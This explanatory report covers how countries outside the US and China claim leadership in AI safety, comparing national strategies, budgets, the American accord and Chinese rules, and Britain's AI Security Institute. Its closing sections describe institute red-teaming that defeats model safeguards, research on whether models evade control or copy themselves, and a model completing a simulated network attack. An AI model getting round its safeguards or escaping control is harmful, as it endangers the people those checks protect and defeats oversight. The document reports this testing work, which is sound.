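# How countries outside the United States and China try to lead in AI safety

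## The countries between the United States and China

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether people misuse them or the systems act in ways their makers did not intend. Companies in the United States and China build most of the most capable systems, but the harm can occur in any country, for example when a criminal uses a model to break into a foreign hospital's computers. Other governments have therefore written AI strategies, set up institutes to test models, passed laws, hosted summits and funded their own models, and many of them claim a leading role in AI safety.

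*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the government of each of these countries has to govern models that foreign companies built, and can neither license nor tax those companies.

### The technology in brief

General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. Researchers were using the term by 2022, without an agreed definition, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 made it a legal category. One model may draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions in products with different names. Its abilities, including the dangerous ones, come from its training and are present in every product that runs on it. A regulator who inspects a single product may therefore miss much of what the underlying model can do.

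A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models existing at a given time. That standard rises whenever a better model appears, so lawmakers who need a fixed threshold base it on the amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training computation is a rough proxy for capability, because an efficiently trained model below the threshold may outperform a less efficiently trained one above it.

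"Compute" is the industry's term for the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train an AI model and then to keep running it for users.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access, which can be cut off. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic, one of the largest American developers, to suspend two models for all its users until the government lifted the controls. Once a model's parameters are published, nobody can shut it off in this way or take it back if it turns out to be dangerous.

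### Who counts as a middle power

Writers on AI policy mostly call the countries in between "middle powers", but scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition. Some rank states by economic and military weight, others by regional influence, conduct in international bodies or how a state's own diplomats describe it. The AI policy analyst Anton Leicht uses the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues think wealth is the wrong test because it excludes countries whose rules matter. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding requirements for AI providers in the study's sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several members of the G7 group of rich democracies.

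A middle power here means a country or bloc that has no developer of frontier models at home but has enough market size, skill or diplomatic influence to affect how people use and govern AI. Without a domestic developer, it cannot regulate the creation of these models. The European Union counts as a middle power, as do its member states.

France and Canada are borderline cases under this definition because Mistral AI, a French company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still class the two countries as middle powers because, according to published outside estimates, neither company had trained a model above California's threshold by the end of July 2026. This is a weak basis for classifying countries, since one large training run could put either country above the threshold without much changing its influence in the world.

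The label "middle powers" also covers very unequal states, and writers differ on which countries to include. Brookings recommends a middle-power coalition, meaning chiefly Europe, Japan and South Korea. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, puts European states at the core, adds Australia, Canada and Japan, and is unsure about India. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, writes of "so-called middle powers" and includes small states. Writers may disagree about what middle powers can achieve largely because they are thinking of different countries.

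### The gap in scale

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, gives these figures for 2025. Private investment means venture capital and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million.

| | Private AI investment (US$ billion) | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 1,953 |
| China | 12.4 | 161 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 172 |
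| France | 4.4 | 84 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 79 |
| India | 4.1 | 108 |
| Germany | 3.9 | 92 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 59 |
| Japan | 1.1 | 56 |

The Chinese figure understates China's spending because it omits government guidance funds, state-initiated investment funds meant both to earn a return and to serve official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that is a little under $8 billion a year, and adding it would still leave China far below the American total for 2025. But the money probably wasn't spread evenly, and the funds are only one channel of state support.

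The table also omits what established companies spend from their own revenue, where the American lead is even larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had given investors by the end of October 2026. The total is $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending for the year, compared with an estimate of about $640 billion in January. Not all of this is for AI, but Brookings, which also counts Oracle, attributes much of it to AI infrastructure. Stanford HAI puts European public contracts for AI from 2013 to 2024 at about $3.7 billion in total, which equals roughly two days of the four companies' forecast capital spending.

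Investment does not fully explain the differences between countries. Britain attracted almost half as much recorded private investment as China in 2025 but has no frontier developer by the definition above, while Chinese models are close to the best American ones. Quartz, reporting the Stanford findings, counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones released in 2025. South Korea's science ministry, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, counts 59 and 35, with eight for South Korea. In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on Arena, which ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. This ranking may understate the gap on hard technical work. Even so, China is plainly further ahead of Britain than the investment table suggests.

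### The American approach in late 2026

The US federal government asks AI developers for voluntary commitments. Most legal obligations that an authority can enforce come from US states.

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave priority to spreading American AI technology abroad, and Capri reads its passages on danger as lip service. That year the administration also turned the US AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change Capri sees as a shift from safety towards winning a race with China. Testing continued, however. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government before release, with the renamed centre leading the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June the president ordered a wider voluntary scheme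 for examining frontier models before public release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In a single page the companies undertake to:

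- monitor their models for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from entering computer systems without permission;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- bring in an independent outside auditor;
- have a committee of the board review what the team and the auditor find.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. Its text allows for the steps to become law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for minimum internal standards and a first board review by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Nobody could yet judge the accord by its audits. None of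 its four layers includes a role for foreign governments.

AI companies in the United States still face some regulation. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and that its chairman helps run a new federal task force that is considering how existing liability law applies to them. California's Senate Bill 53 places duties on frontier developers concerning catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. State legislatures enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills before them in 2025, according to a trade group's count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That count includes AI bills of all kinds, so it is a poor guide to rules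 on frontier safety.

The administration wants to override many of these state laws but has not done so by statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on them. The administration has since tried an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). States also scale back their laws on their own. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices to consumers, and the privacy group EPIC complained that the new version drops many of the old safety and testing requirements.

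Federal rules are stricter about who may have the technology. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such controls can matter more to a middle power than any safety rule, because they determine whether it gets the chips and models.

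Some of this may change in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and one of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier AI, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand safety incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help build their successors, though the bill's Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes.

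### The Chinese approach

China's central government imposes binding rules on AI companies, mostly for one kind of service at a time. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, make a company that offers a text or image generator to the Chinese public responsible for what the generator produces. If the service can influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Separate rules cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and the labelling of AI-generated content.

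These rules serve the political control of speech as well as safety, and they cover less than their reputation suggests. The 2023 measures exempt research and any model that a company does not offer to the public inside China, so they do little to protect a Brazilian firm that downloads a Chinese model and runs it in Brazil.

China has a large industrial policy alongside its rules. In 2025 the government announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, in addition to its older guidance funds. Brookings notes that the current five-year plan puts AI-powered robotics at the centre of industrial strategy, and China already accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

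Chinese companies also release many of their models as open weights. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American models in February 2025. Near-frontier Chinese models have since become so cheap to obtain that Brookings judges other countries have less commercial reason to build their own general-purpose models. According to Capri, the Chinese government is also pursuing a national interest, using the United Nations and its own Global AI Governance Action Plan to promote Chinese standards, open-source infrastructure and ties to Chinese companies.

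China does more than control its AI sector. Besides this investment and release, it produces research on responsible AI. Chinese authors published 812 papers on the subject in 2025, against 394 from the United States, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, which relays the Stanford data. Responsible AI also covers privacy and fairness, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality. The figure is therefore weak evidence that China leads in safety research, but fairly good evidence that Chinese researchers work on more than censorship.

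### Three meanings of leadership

A government that claims to lead in AI safety may mean that it does the research, sets the rules or brings other states together. Each takes different resources, and a country can succeed at one while failing at the others.

Leadership in research means finding out what advanced models can do, how they fail and how to make them safer. It takes skilled staff, compute and access to the models, preferably before release. A country can do this research without passing a law, but developers can then refuse access. The sensible measure of success is whether developers or other governments act on the findings.

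A country leads in rules when companies abroad change their conduct because of its law, or when other legislatures copy it. Market size matters most, because developers that want access to a country's customers have a reason to comply. The EU AI Act is the most ambitious attempt by a middle power, but it is unusual. Schwab and colleagues find that middle powers' policies on the models themselves tend to build the capacity to observe them without imposing duties on their developers. Such a state may know a great deal about a dangerous model but have no power to keep it off the market.

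Convening means getting governments and companies to meet and agree on something. Britain did this with the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and in the same year Japan led the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A convenor needs trust and diplomatic weight, but not laboratories or a large market. Signatures matter only if the signatories go on to do something they would not otherwise have done. The United States and China also convene other countries. The United States has gathered its partners on AI supply chains in a group called Pax Silica, and in July 2026 China launched a World AI Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members.

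## National strategy documents and the claim to lead

A national AI strategy is a government's statement of what it wants from AI and how it intends to get it. It has no legal force, so companies can ignore it and the next government can drop it without a vote in parliament.

Governments publish strategies anyway because they give officials in different departments a common goal. Ministers also use them to assign money and make particular bodies responsible for spending it. Investors and allied governments read them for signs of what the state will buy, fund and regulate. When Canada published its strategy in June 2026, the telecoms company Bell was already investing billions in a data centre in Saskatchewan. Bell's chief executive said the strategy set a clear direction for supporting Canadian companies, according to CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training,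 adoption and startups* (2026), a repost of a Globe and Mail report.

A claim to lead is part of what a national strategy signals, and it is easy to make. Readers can check it against the funding and dates in the document, and then against what the government did afterwards.

### Britain from 2021 to 2026

Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 was a ten-year plan to make the country a "global AI superpower". Its three parts were investment in research and skills, the spread of AI through the economy, and governance, which included safety. The government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk from a very capable AI whose goals differ from human goals, but it had no body that could test a model for such dangers. It set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year of the Bletchley Park summit, and later ministers could cite the institute as an achievement.

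The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) cites the country's record on AI safety in support of a plan for economic growth. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, commissioned the plan from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. It contains 50 recommendations on infrastructure, adoption and British AI companies. In his foreword, Kyle writes that Britain has a particular responsibility to lead the world in seizing AI's opportunities, "as we have done on AI safety". Clifford lists the UK's AI Safety Institute among the strengths his plan needs to be credible, along with the universities, the start-ups and the London offices of the big AI companies. He also calls the institute a growing source of international influence, and he wants a new government headhunting team to build on its success in attracting talent.

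The claim about talent has the strongest support. A year later, ministers reported that this team had helped the institute grow to more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The argument that safety work will lead to growth is much weaker, because success at testing other companies' models is little evidence that a country will succeed at building an AI industry. Building one takes far more capital than testing does, and Britain attracts only a small fraction of the capital that the United States does.

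Only two of the plan's 50 recommendations are mainly about safety. Clifford asks the government to keep funding and expanding the institute, and to support the firms and tools that check whether AI products work as their makers claim. He also wants ministers to say quickly how they will regulate frontier models, though he regards Britain's light-touch approach as a strength to preserve.

Clifford's second argument connecting growth and safety is more ambitious. If AI keeps advancing at the rate of the past five years, he expects it to be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029. He argues that the people and countries that decide how these systems operate will then also decide what values they reflect and how safe they are. He concludes that Britain must be an "AI maker, not just an AI taker", with its own companies at the frontier. In his view, private investors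 will not fund a new challenger while the leading firms are so far ahead, so the state has to help, as Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board once did. He proposes a unit called UK Sovereign AI that would offer companies investment, computing sites and public data. In exchange, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the companies govern their AI.

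Clifford counts DeepMind as a local winner, but Google owns it, so an American parent company has final control over its models. DeepMind's London headquarters may already give Britain influence, but if that influence depends on ownership, Britain needs a company that doesn't yet exist.

Clifford also calls the plan an asymmetric bet, meaning that investing too little would hurt Britain more than investing too much, because today's AI is useful even if progress slows. This is a good argument for putting AI into hospitals and buying computers that researchers can use for many purposes, but a weaker one for backing a national champion, since a frontier company that falls behind soon loses much of its value.

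In January 2026 ministers published a progress report, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), subtitled "One Year On". They said they had met 38 of the 50 recommendations. These are some of the main ones:

| Clifford's recommendation, January 2025 | The government's account, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least one AI Growth Zone, an area with faster planning approval and power supply for data centres | Five zones, with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs |
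| At least 20 times more public research compute by 2030 | £2 billion committed; a new supercomputer running in Bristol and a sixfold expansion due in Cambridge |
| At least five valuable public datasets for AI researchers | A start on this, including a health data service with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome foundation |
| A scholarship programme with 100 students at first | Scholarships for hundreds of master's students at nine universities |
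| Continued growth of the AI Safety Institute | £240 million, more than 100 researchers and tests of 30 frontier models |
| A unit to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI | A Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, its next phase due in April 2026 |

The count of 38 is the government's assessment of its own work, and it gives every recommendation equal weight, whether Clifford asked ministers to "consider" the potential of the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, or to multiply public compute by 20. In the report, ministers referred readers to an online dashboard for the 12 unmet recommendations instead of listing them. They also did not mention reform of the copyright rules on training data or clarity about the regulation of frontier models, both of which Clifford had called urgent.

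Some of the figures also measure less than they seem to. The UK government describes the £28.2 billion as investment that the Growth Zones are generating, but it also says the zones have yet to move from designation to delivery, so presumably much of the money had not been spent. It reports a million free AI courses as progress towards training ten million workers, but one worker can take several courses, and its report doesn't give the number of people who took them.

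The claims about the safety institute are easier to believe. Its £240 million is almost half the Sovereign AI Unit's maximum funding. By 2026 ministers had changed their reasons for paying for safety. In the progress report they call safe and trusted AI a precondition for growth, because they think people will accept the technology only if they trust it. The Canadian government built its whole strategy on that idea.

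### The contents of Canada's "AI for All"

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched "AI for All" at a Toronto hospital on 4 June 2026, about half a year later than planned. The full text, the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), has six pillars:

- protecting Canadians and their democracy, with new privacy and online safety laws and a larger safety institute;
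- empowering Canadians, with free AI training and up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people;
- shared prosperity, with help for smaller firms that want to use AI and wider use of it in public services;
- a sovereign foundation of computing, data and research talent under Canadian control;
- larger Canadian AI companies, with growth capital and government contracts;
- partnerships with allied countries, including an alliance with Germany.

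Canada's government claims to lead in AI research. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, who did groundbreaking work on modern AI in Canada, and says the country is "genuinely a global leader" by the measure most important for long-term competitiveness. It also counts Cohere among a handful of frontier model companies in the world. This is a generous use of "frontier", since Cohere falls below California's computing threshold for the term.

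Canada's strategy openly acknowledges a national weakness, which is that few Canadian firms use AI. About 12 per cent of businesses used it to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized firms the share was about 8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in France and 26 per cent in Germany. The strategy's main target is to raise the share for all businesses from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034.

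The 60 per cent target is less demanding than it looks, because it requires adoption to rise by a little over five percentage points a year. According to *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the November 2026 federal budget by the law firm Gowling WLG, the share of firms using AI rose from 6.1 per cent in 2024 to 19.2 per cent in 2026, or about six and a half points a year. Adoption in Canada was already growing fast enough before most of the strategy's money could have reached firms. If it reaches 60 per cent, it will be hard to tell how much the government contributed.

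The result will also depend on how the government measures adoption. A report by the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada, published the day before the strategy's launch, found that 30 per cent of small and medium-sized firms used generative AI tools (cited in Hemmadi and Osman, 2026, *Canada’s new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth*). That is nearly four times the strategy's figure for firms of that size. A firm where an employee drafts emails with a chatbot might count as an adopter in only one of the two surveys.

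The Canadian government promises a "world-leading" public supercomputer by 2031 but gives no price or location. It also expects agreements with private companies to provide 850 megawatts of data centre capacity by 2030. The strategy cites an estimate that commercial users in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts by then, so these agreements would cover about 15 per cent of that. The government accepts that large foreign cloud companies will supply much of the rest.

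### The safety institute's share of the money

Canada's AI strategy gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models. That is about US$36 million at the exchange rate in Reuters' *Canada says AI strategy will help create 250,000 jobs* (2026).

Working out what share of the new money this is takes some care, because the launch announcement by the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) contains no total and outside counts disagree. *Canada's 'AI for All' strategy has ambitious growth targets*, an analysis on the site Phys.org, gives more than C$2 billion. The Globe and Mail counted more than C$2.3 billion, Gowling WLG has C$2.7 billion, and iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) arrives at C$2.86 billion. The strategy itself puts a price on these new items:

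| Item | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund, which subsidises computing for smaller firms | 700 |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which can buy shares in AI companies | 500 |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | 500 |
| AI mission to improve health care | 200 |
| Commercial programmes at the national AI institutes | 130 |
| Health Sector Data Space | 100 |
| Expansion of VITAL, a hospital data platform | 100 |
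| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 |
| Creative Technology Program | 50 |
| **Total** | **2,330** |

The best figure is about C$2.3 billion. iPhone in Canada gives a higher total because it adds C$500 million for LIFT, a programme that helps smaller firms pay for AI tools, and C$30 million for teaching digital skills in schools. Hemmadi and Osman report that the government had announced both in April.

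The true figure could be C$200 million lower if the two health data projects are part of the health mission, as DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) treats them. The strategy lists them separately and doesn't say whether they overlap. Counting them once gives C$2.13 billion, which would explain the reports of "more than C$2 billion". The C$2.7 billion in Gowling WLG's summary is harder to reconstruct. It may include promises for which the strategy gives no cost, such as an increase in publicly funded research chairs from 130 to nearly 200.

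Canada gives its safety institute about 2 per cent of the new money, whichever total is used. The share is 2.1 per cent of C$2.33 billion, 2.3 per cent of the lowest total and 1.7 per cent of the highest.

This share understates what Canada spends on safety. It leaves out the institute's existing budget and several measures for which the strategy gives no cost, such as work on technical standards and a certificate for trustworthy AI products. It also leaves out later decisions. In September 2026 Canada announced C$150 million, three times what the strategy gives the institute, for LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI. The November budget proposed another C$176.3 million over five years for a digital safety and data protection commission, though much of its work would concern privacy and social media.

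However, these sums do not replace funding for the institute. A grant to LawZero may produce valuable research, but it doesn't give the state more people to examine the models that Canadians already use. Britain's priorities look different, since its safety institute received almost half as much as the maximum for its Sovereign AI Unit, while Canada's received a tenth as much as the new fund for AI companies.

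### The complaint that Canada spreads its money too widely

Jim Balsillie, a former head of the company that made the BlackBerry phone, criticised the strategy most harshly: "Hype, spray and pray is not a strategy." Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group, found useful measures in it but no clear way for Canadian AI firms to become globally competitive. Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, which promotes policy ideas from entrepreneurs, complained that it adds a dozen programmes to more than 130 that founders already struggle to navigate. All three comments appear in CFA.

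The budget lines only partly support this, because the new money is fairly concentrated, with 73 per cent going to the three largest items. It spreads out later, when the funds pay it to companies. The regional initiative works through seven development agencies, and Hemmadi and Osman report that it usually gives each project between C$125,000 and C$5 million. By June the Compute Access Fund had awarded C$66 million to 44 companies, an average of C$1.5 million each. It had used less than a quarter of its original C$300 million when the government promised it C$700 million more.

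The Canadian government wants both wide adoption of AI and national champions. Small payments to many firms are a reasonable way to get more businesses using AI, but they will not produce a rival to OpenAI, and critics mostly judge the strategy by whether it will create national champions. The government has since put much more money behind a single company, agreeing to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. That investment is separate from the strategy and equals more than two-thirds of the strategy's new money.

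A more serious objection is that Canadians may not profit from adoption. Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, told the Globe and Mail that the government takes it on faith that adoption will bring prosperity. The intellectual property lawyer Jim Hinton sees no credible plan for Canadians to own the rights to the technology. If most Canadian firms bought subscriptions to American models, Canada could meet its 60 per cent target while becoming more dependent on the United States. The target is still worth something because adoption might raise productivity, but it doesn't measure the sovereignty the government says it wants.

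The strategy also had supporters. Louis Tetu, executive chairman of the software company Coveo and a member of the task force that advised the government, said that putting adoption at the centre was critical. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the growth fund as a way to keep start-ups from moving to the United States. Both men's companies stand to gain from government support for AI. According to DLA Piper, experts also worried that the strategy had few deadlines or performance measures and did not make clear who in government would be accountable for the results.

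### Trust and adoption

The Canadian government argues that safety laws and testing will speed up AI adoption, because Canadians distrust AI and people won't use a technology they consider dangerous. This is its reply to those who think safety slows business down. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a press release from the day after the launch, summarizes the argument as "Trust makes adoption possible."

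There is good evidence that Canadians are wary of AI. The strategy cites a study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranks Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and 44th for AI training and literacy. Half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity. The government concludes that low trust and literacy are the main limits on adoption.

The Canadian government's own figures point to a reason other than distrust for businesses' hesitation. Of the Canadian firms that don't use AI, 78 per cent told the national statistics office that they could not see how it would benefit their goods or services. The government calls this a "translation problem" rather than resistance. Adoption has also roughly tripled since 2024, while trust still lags according to BetaKit's *Feds make good on AI Strategy pledge with $500-million top-up*. Distrust may have slowed Canadian firms'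 adoption of AI, but it didn't prevent it.

The argument is more convincing for projects that need the public's agreement than for decisions that don't, such as a company's choice of accounting software. Canada, for example, wants to link hospital records from several provinces so that researchers can use them to develop AI, and patients who fear misuse may object.

Trust is also different from safety. Helen Hayes, a fellow at Simon Fraser University, said that the government treats public distrust as a problem of literacy, and that "literacy is not a substitute for safety". A training course can make people more comfortable with an unsafe product, while an honest test that finds a serious fault will protect them but make them less comfortable. A government that funds safety mainly to encourage adoption has only a weak reason to continue once adoption rises anyway, as it is doing in Canada.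 The risk of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital or a power grid is a better reason, but the strategy gives cyber and national security threats only a few lines. It leaves binding rules to separate bills on privacy and online safety.

### Six other strategies

Other middle powers make similar claims. Japan's first Basic Plan for AI and Australia's National AI Plan both date from December 2025. France announced the third phase of its strategy in February 2025. India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, and Singapore published its second national strategy in December 2023. South Korea set its current goal in 2024, and the president elected in 2025 kept it. The table shows the position at the end of 2025.

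| | Stated goal | Money | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | To be one of the world's top three AI powers | About ₩10 trillion for AI in the 2026 state budget | A safety institute, opened in 2024 |
| Japan | To be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI | About ¥1 trillion over five years for domestic AI development | A stronger safety institute |
| Singapore | AI for the public good, "for Singapore and the world" | More than S$1 billion over five years | A trusted environment for AI, as one of ten building blocks |
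| India | To make AI in India and make it work for India | About ₹104 billion over five years | "Safe and trusted AI", as one of seven parts |
| Australia | To capture the opportunities, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe | More than A$460 million already available or committed | A$29.9 million for a new safety institute |
| France | To make France an AI power | €109 billion in investment pledges, mostly private | A national institute for AI evaluation and security, created in 2025 |

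The figures in the money column are not comparable enough to rank these countries. South Korea's covers one year of public spending and India's covers five. Australia's is largely money the government had already promised, and France's comes mostly from companies and foreign funds that could still decide not to invest.

South Korea is the most open about the rank it seeks. It aims for the top three, which in practice concedes the first two places to the United States and China. Britain and Canada are less direct about the two powers. Kyle warned in 2025 that Britain risked falling behind the United States and China, but Clifford's plan seeks to attract American companies as partners. The Canadian strategy criticises "hegemons and hyperscalers" without naming the countries it means, and it promises to keep welcoming foreign data centres. Both governments want to depend less on American technology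 but continue to buy it.

### Telling a commitment from an aspiration

The eight governments tend to choose different measures of leadership, each favoring one by which it does well or could do well. Britain cites its safety institute, Canada its researchers, and Japan its ease of doing business, which nobody can measure exactly. All eight include safety in their plans. Spending on it can be compared with other AI spending only in Britain and Canada, and both give much less money to safety than to computing and support for companies.

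A government's promise is worth most when it specifies an amount of money, a body to spend it and a date, and when the government can keep it without anyone else's help. Canada's promise of C$500 million for regional AI programmes specified the amount and the body from the start, and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, later released the money, to be spent over five years. The promised public supercomputer has a date but no stated cost, and the certificate for trustworthy products has neither. The 60 per cent adoption target has a date, but private businesses will decide whether Canada meets it.

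The wording often shows how firm a promise is. "Invest" commits a government to more than "support" does, and "explore" commits it to almost nothing. Canada said in its November 2026 budget that it was exploring a Technology Stability Board that would assess whether advanced models are safe and remain under human control, according to BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026). The board could become one of the more important safety bodies in any middle power, or it could achieve nothing. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, as with the £500 million for Britain's Sovereign AI Unit. In its strategy, Canada promises to help create "up to" 250,000 jobs on one page and projects "over" 250,000 on another, so the figure is best read as a hope.

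A government's record also helps in judging its promises. Canada promises to be an "anchor customer" for its AI companies, buying their products early so that the companies can cite the contracts when selling abroad. Hemmadi and Osman recall that earlier federal attempts to buy from innovative firms failed, and that Ottawa gutted the last such programme in February 2024 because departments kept missing their spending obligations.

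## State institutes that test AI models

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States founded its own the same month. Until then, governments had mostly relied on developers' own accounts of their models. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said that AI companies could not "mark their own homework".

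### The British institute's money, staff and place in government

Britain's AI Security Institute began in April 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit and took its current name in February 2025. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science and technology department that had housed it and moved the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, oversees it.

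The AI Security Institute puts its budget at £66 million a year and has priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public compute. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, calls it the best-funded agency of its kind and puts the budget of its American equivalent at $10 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice the institute's current annual budget, but its effect depends on how many years the money has to cover.

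The companies whose models the institute tests spend far more than it does. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* notes that Anthropic had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in 2025, over 130 times the institute's annual budget.

The institute's technical staff of more than 100 come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead a team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI, so the institute's findings can reach the prime minister directly.

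### How the institute tests a model

Britain's AI Security Institute needs a developer's consent to test a model before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to demand access. By February 2026, it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, and Google DeepMind had given it early access to Gemini 3.

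Outsiders can't easily check how complete this access is. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same access to their latest models as Google had. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary answers.

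Once it has a model, the institute measures dangerous abilities, such as how much the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Its other main task is to try to defeat the safeguards meant to stop the model from giving such help. The institute needs both results because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker model with poor ones.

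Other tests cover what a model does without a malicious user. The institute studies whether models behave as their developers intend, whether people can keep control of a model that doesn't, and whether a model could copy itself or evade control. It also studies how AI systems influence people's opinions.

Testing continues after a model is released, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Later tests are useful because developers change their safeguards and users find new ways around them. Testing after release is also the usual way to examine an open-weight model from a company that has no agreement with Britain.

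The developer gets the results. Davies, a computer scientist at the AI Security Institute, told The Star that the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". British officials and allied governments also receive some findings, and the public gets selected reports. The institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive. This is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help anyone trying to defeat it, but it means outside researchers cannot check much of the work.

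The developer then decides whether to repair the fault, delay the release or go ahead anyway. In at least one case, the institute found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before the launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. The Star reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. These results reflect well on the testers, but they also mean that developers keep submitting models with major gaps.

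### The simulated network attack

In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts. A later version of the model did so in six of ten.

A long sequence is a hard test because one failure can ruin the whole attempt. If every step were equally difficult and success at one had no effect on the next, a model that succeeded at each step with probability *p* would finish all 32 with probability *p*³². It would need to succeed at about 96.3 per cent of the steps it tries to finish three times in ten, and at about 98.4 per cent to finish six times in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can double the number of completed attacks.

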